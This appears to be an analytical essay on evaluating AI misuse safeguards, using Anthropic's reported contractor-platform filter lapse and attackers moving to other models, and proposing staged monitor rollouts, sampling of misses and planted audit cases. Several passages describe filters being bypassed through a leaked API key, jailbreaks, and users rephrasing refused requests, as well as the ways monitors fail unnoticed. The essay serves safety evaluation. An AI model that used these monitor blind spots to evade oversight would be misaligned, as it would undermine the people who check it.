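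The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally left its human-feedback platforms without biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nobody reviewed anything the classifiers might have caught.

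Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 conversations they read, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

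The review is reassuring about the 62 ordinary conversations but less so about the red-teaming. If staff find no misuse in 30 transcripts chosen at random from 378, the full set could still contain up to about 35 cases, at 95% confidence. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have provided access. The attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job, so reading a larger sample for content alone might not be enough. A reviewer would have to compare the questions with the contractor's assigned work.

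The episode is also weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic removed the filters for the public. The contractors' employers knew who they were, and most of their conversations were short. They may have been far less likely to attempt misuse than an anonymous user with a stolen card.

The incident is better evidence about how a layer of monitoring can fail unnoticed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several layers of internal monitoring, including offline checks on Claude Code and reviews of proposed code changes, and rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It has since corrected that rating to low and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. In another incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview without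 its biological filters. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip led Anthropic to close it.

Independent checks of these arguments are limited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one. The Next Web reports that the trust did not do so in August. Anthropic did ask a Claude model to review the draft, and published its criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. This review was useful but not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own product. The UK AI Security Institute has attacked the filters directly, and thezvi gathers from the report that the institute finds new jailbreaks much more successfully than Anthropic's other methods do. This is a good reason to involve outsiders and to be cautious about Anthropic's own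 estimates of how hard its filters are to defeat.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

A filter can work perfectly and still prevent few attacks if people can get the same help from another provider or an open-weight model. Suppose a filter stops 80 of 100 attackers, and 60 of those 80 get what they need elsewhere. Attacks using the provider's model fall by 80%, but total attacks fall by only 20%.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that has reviewed Anthropic's threat data, warns that the company sees misuse only of its own models. Skilled attackers may avoid those models, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. The firm also notes that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data, and suggests that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. That is plausible, but they may also have taken their phishing to a model with weaker filters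 or become better at hiding it.

The September cases show attackers moving between services, though not how often. The activist who used stolen keys checked findings from several AI models, and a Russian-speaking criminal automatically moved his work onto victims' API keys when he obtained them. A banned user can also open another account, and Anthropic said it expected the person in Bangladesh to try.

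Displacement is less of a problem when the alternatives are worse or have similar safeguards. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may take longer, make more mistakes or fail. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced bioweapon classifiers similar to its own, which leaves blocked attackers with fewer unprotected models to use. Public hacking frameworks let attackers choose between models, so one provider's filter may do less to reduce the total number of cyber attacks.

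To measure displacement, researchers need data from outside the provider. They could examine whether attacks on potential victims fall after one company tightens its filters, or whether other companies then catch more of the same groups. Providers already share details of known attackers with one another, and could use those details to count how many banned groups reappear on another service within, say, 90 days. That count would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them.

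### Better detection and more reported incidents

Improved monitoring can make a provider's record look worse. If 100 agents exceed their authority in one year and the monitor catches 20, the provider reports 20 incidents. If 60 do so the next year and a better monitor catches 45, the provider reports 45. Reported incidents have more than doubled, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%.

In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, US lawmakers complained that one of Anthropic's incidents had gone undetected from April 2026 until July. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A chart of incidents by discovery date would make it look as if Claude became dangerous in July, because that was when Anthropic checked for incidents.

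Researchers can reduce this distortion by dating each incident from when it began and searching every period with the same tools. Anthropic's later search of 481 million old transcripts did something like this for its internal tests. For ZDR customers, the old conversations no longer exist, so researchers couldn't check whether a rise in recorded incidents after a new monitor was introduced was due to better detection.

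### Refusals by the model itself

Monitors can also get credit for stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway. In the 2025 red-teaming, Claude's training alone stopped about 86% of sampled attempts. Adding filters raised this to 99.5%, but a company that reported only the combined figure might credit the filters with all of it.

The safeguards overlap, so the order in which testers add them changes how much each appears to contribute. The filters would probably have caught many of the 86 requests that the model refused. A fairer test would send the same requests through four versions of the system: one with neither safeguard, one with refusals alone, one with filters alone, and one with both. This would show how many attempts each safeguard stops by itself and how many more the filters stop when the model already refuses some.

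Refusals and account monitoring often serve different purposes. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user changed the request and attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude refused some requests from a company running an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, the user negotiated milder wording. The refusals stopped particular requests, but the users could keep working until Anthropic's investigators found and closed their accounts.

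### Introducing a monitor in stages

A provider could get a much better answer by introducing a new monitor to comparable customers at different times, in an order chosen by lot. The customers who are still waiting then show what would have happened without it:

effect = change in the early group − change in the waiting group

Suppose incidents fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 customers in the early group and from 20 to 17 in the waiting group. The waiting group's drop suggests that 3 of the early group's 8 fewer incidents per 1,000 would have disappeared without the monitor, perhaps because the model improved. The monitor's estimated effect is therefore 5 fewer incidents per 1,000, rather than the 8 found by comparing the early group before and after.

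Both groups would keep the existing filters, including those for biological weapons, so the study would test only what the new monitor adds and would not expose anyone to more danger than before.

The provider could count thefts and break-ins that customers discover through their own security reviews, as long as both groups carry out the same reviews. It should not use the new monitor to count incidents, because the early group would then appear to have more of them. It should also allow for attackers who move from monitored customers to those still waiting, because this shift would exaggerate the monitor's benefit. One way is to introduce the monitor to a whole industry or region at once and compare that industry or region with others.

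Serious incidents are rare, so the groups have to be large. If a share a of customers has an incident each year without the monitor and a share b has one with it, a one-year comparison at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with

customers per group = 7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

A study needs about 2,400 customers in each group to detect a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1%, and about 47,000 in each to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Several providers might have to combine their results, or study a more common problem such as stolen API keys. Introducing the monitor in several steps would change these numbers, but studying rare incidents would still require many customers.

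ZDR doesn't prevent this part of the study, because the provider can assign customers and collect totals without storing conversations. But customers with ZDR have to investigate incidents themselves, and those who keep poor logs would find fewer incidents. Organisations with ZDR may also differ from others in size and security, so researchers should compare organisations with ZDR with each other. The gradual introduction of a system such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would be a good opportunity for the study if the provider chose at random which customers received it first.

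### Counting the misses

The study also needs an estimate of how many attacks the monitor misses. Sampling unflagged requests at random is impractical when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer would read about 2 million requests to find each miss. Reading a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold would be much more efficient. If 50,000 such requests contained 4 of the day's 5 misses, a reviewer would find one for every 12,500 requests read.

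The reviewers would still need a random sample from every other range of scores. For each range, they divide the number of misses found by the share of requests they read, then add the results:

estimated misses = sum of (misses found ÷ share read) for all ranges

If reviewers read 10% of the requests in one score range and find 2 misses, they estimate that the range contains 20. Among requests with very low scores, they may find no misses and can then give only an upper limit on the number, which could be large. Those requests matter because a skilled attacker tries to write prompts that score low.

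Under ZDR, the provider can't go back and read unflagged requests. It could run a slower, more accurate monitor on a random sample of these requests while processing them, and keep only the verdicts. This would measure how often the two monitors disagree, but not how often both are wrong. Customers who keep their own logs could read a sample and report the totals to the provider, though few would want to have staff look for what the provider missed.

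Another method uses two ways of finding attackers. Suppose monitoring catches 80 malicious accounts in a year, and tips from journalists, victims and other companies identify 20, of which 8 had already been caught by the monitor. It caught 8 of the 20, or 40%, so the estimated total is

80 ÷ 0.4 = 200 accounts

This assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch an account whether or not outsiders can find it. Noisy attackers are probably easier for both to find, so the true total may well be higher. But providers already receive such tips and could easily publish the overlap. With a ZDR customer, a provider may be able to connect a tip to an account through network addresses or payment details, but it could not read the conversations to confirm what the account was used for.

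### Planting test cases and letting outsiders check

Auditors can measure the provider's whole response by planting simulated attacks in live traffic without telling the reviewers. Some attacks should arrive in a single request, while others should build up over several weeks or come from several accounts to test monitoring across requests. The auditors would record whether the monitor raised an alert, whether a person understood it, and how long the provider took to act. Auditing only the classifier would not have revealed why OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

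Planted cases can still make a monitor seem more effective than it is if the people who write them know how it works. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute should write the cases, keep them secret until the test is over, and include attacks unlike those the provider has already caught.

ZDR interferes least with this part. A tester can open an account with the same zero-retention settings as a real customer and send only invented material, which puts nobody's privacy at risk. If the customer reviews alerts, as in Anthropic's newer system, a customer would also have to agree to take part. Some tests of that system should have the customer play the attacker and dismiss its own alerts, because the design looks weakest there.

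Outside researchers should receive all the results, including the failures, and be free to publish them without the provider's approval. They should also agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, someone disappointed by the results could decide afterward that many of the incidents were not serious enough to count.

For customers without ZDR, the researchers could reread a sample of stored conversations under strict confidentiality to check whether the provider had classified them correctly. For ZDR customers, they would have the planted cases, the classifier results and the totals that customers report. They could also ask some of these customers for access to their logs, but the companies that agreed would probably be the ones with the best logs and the least to hide.
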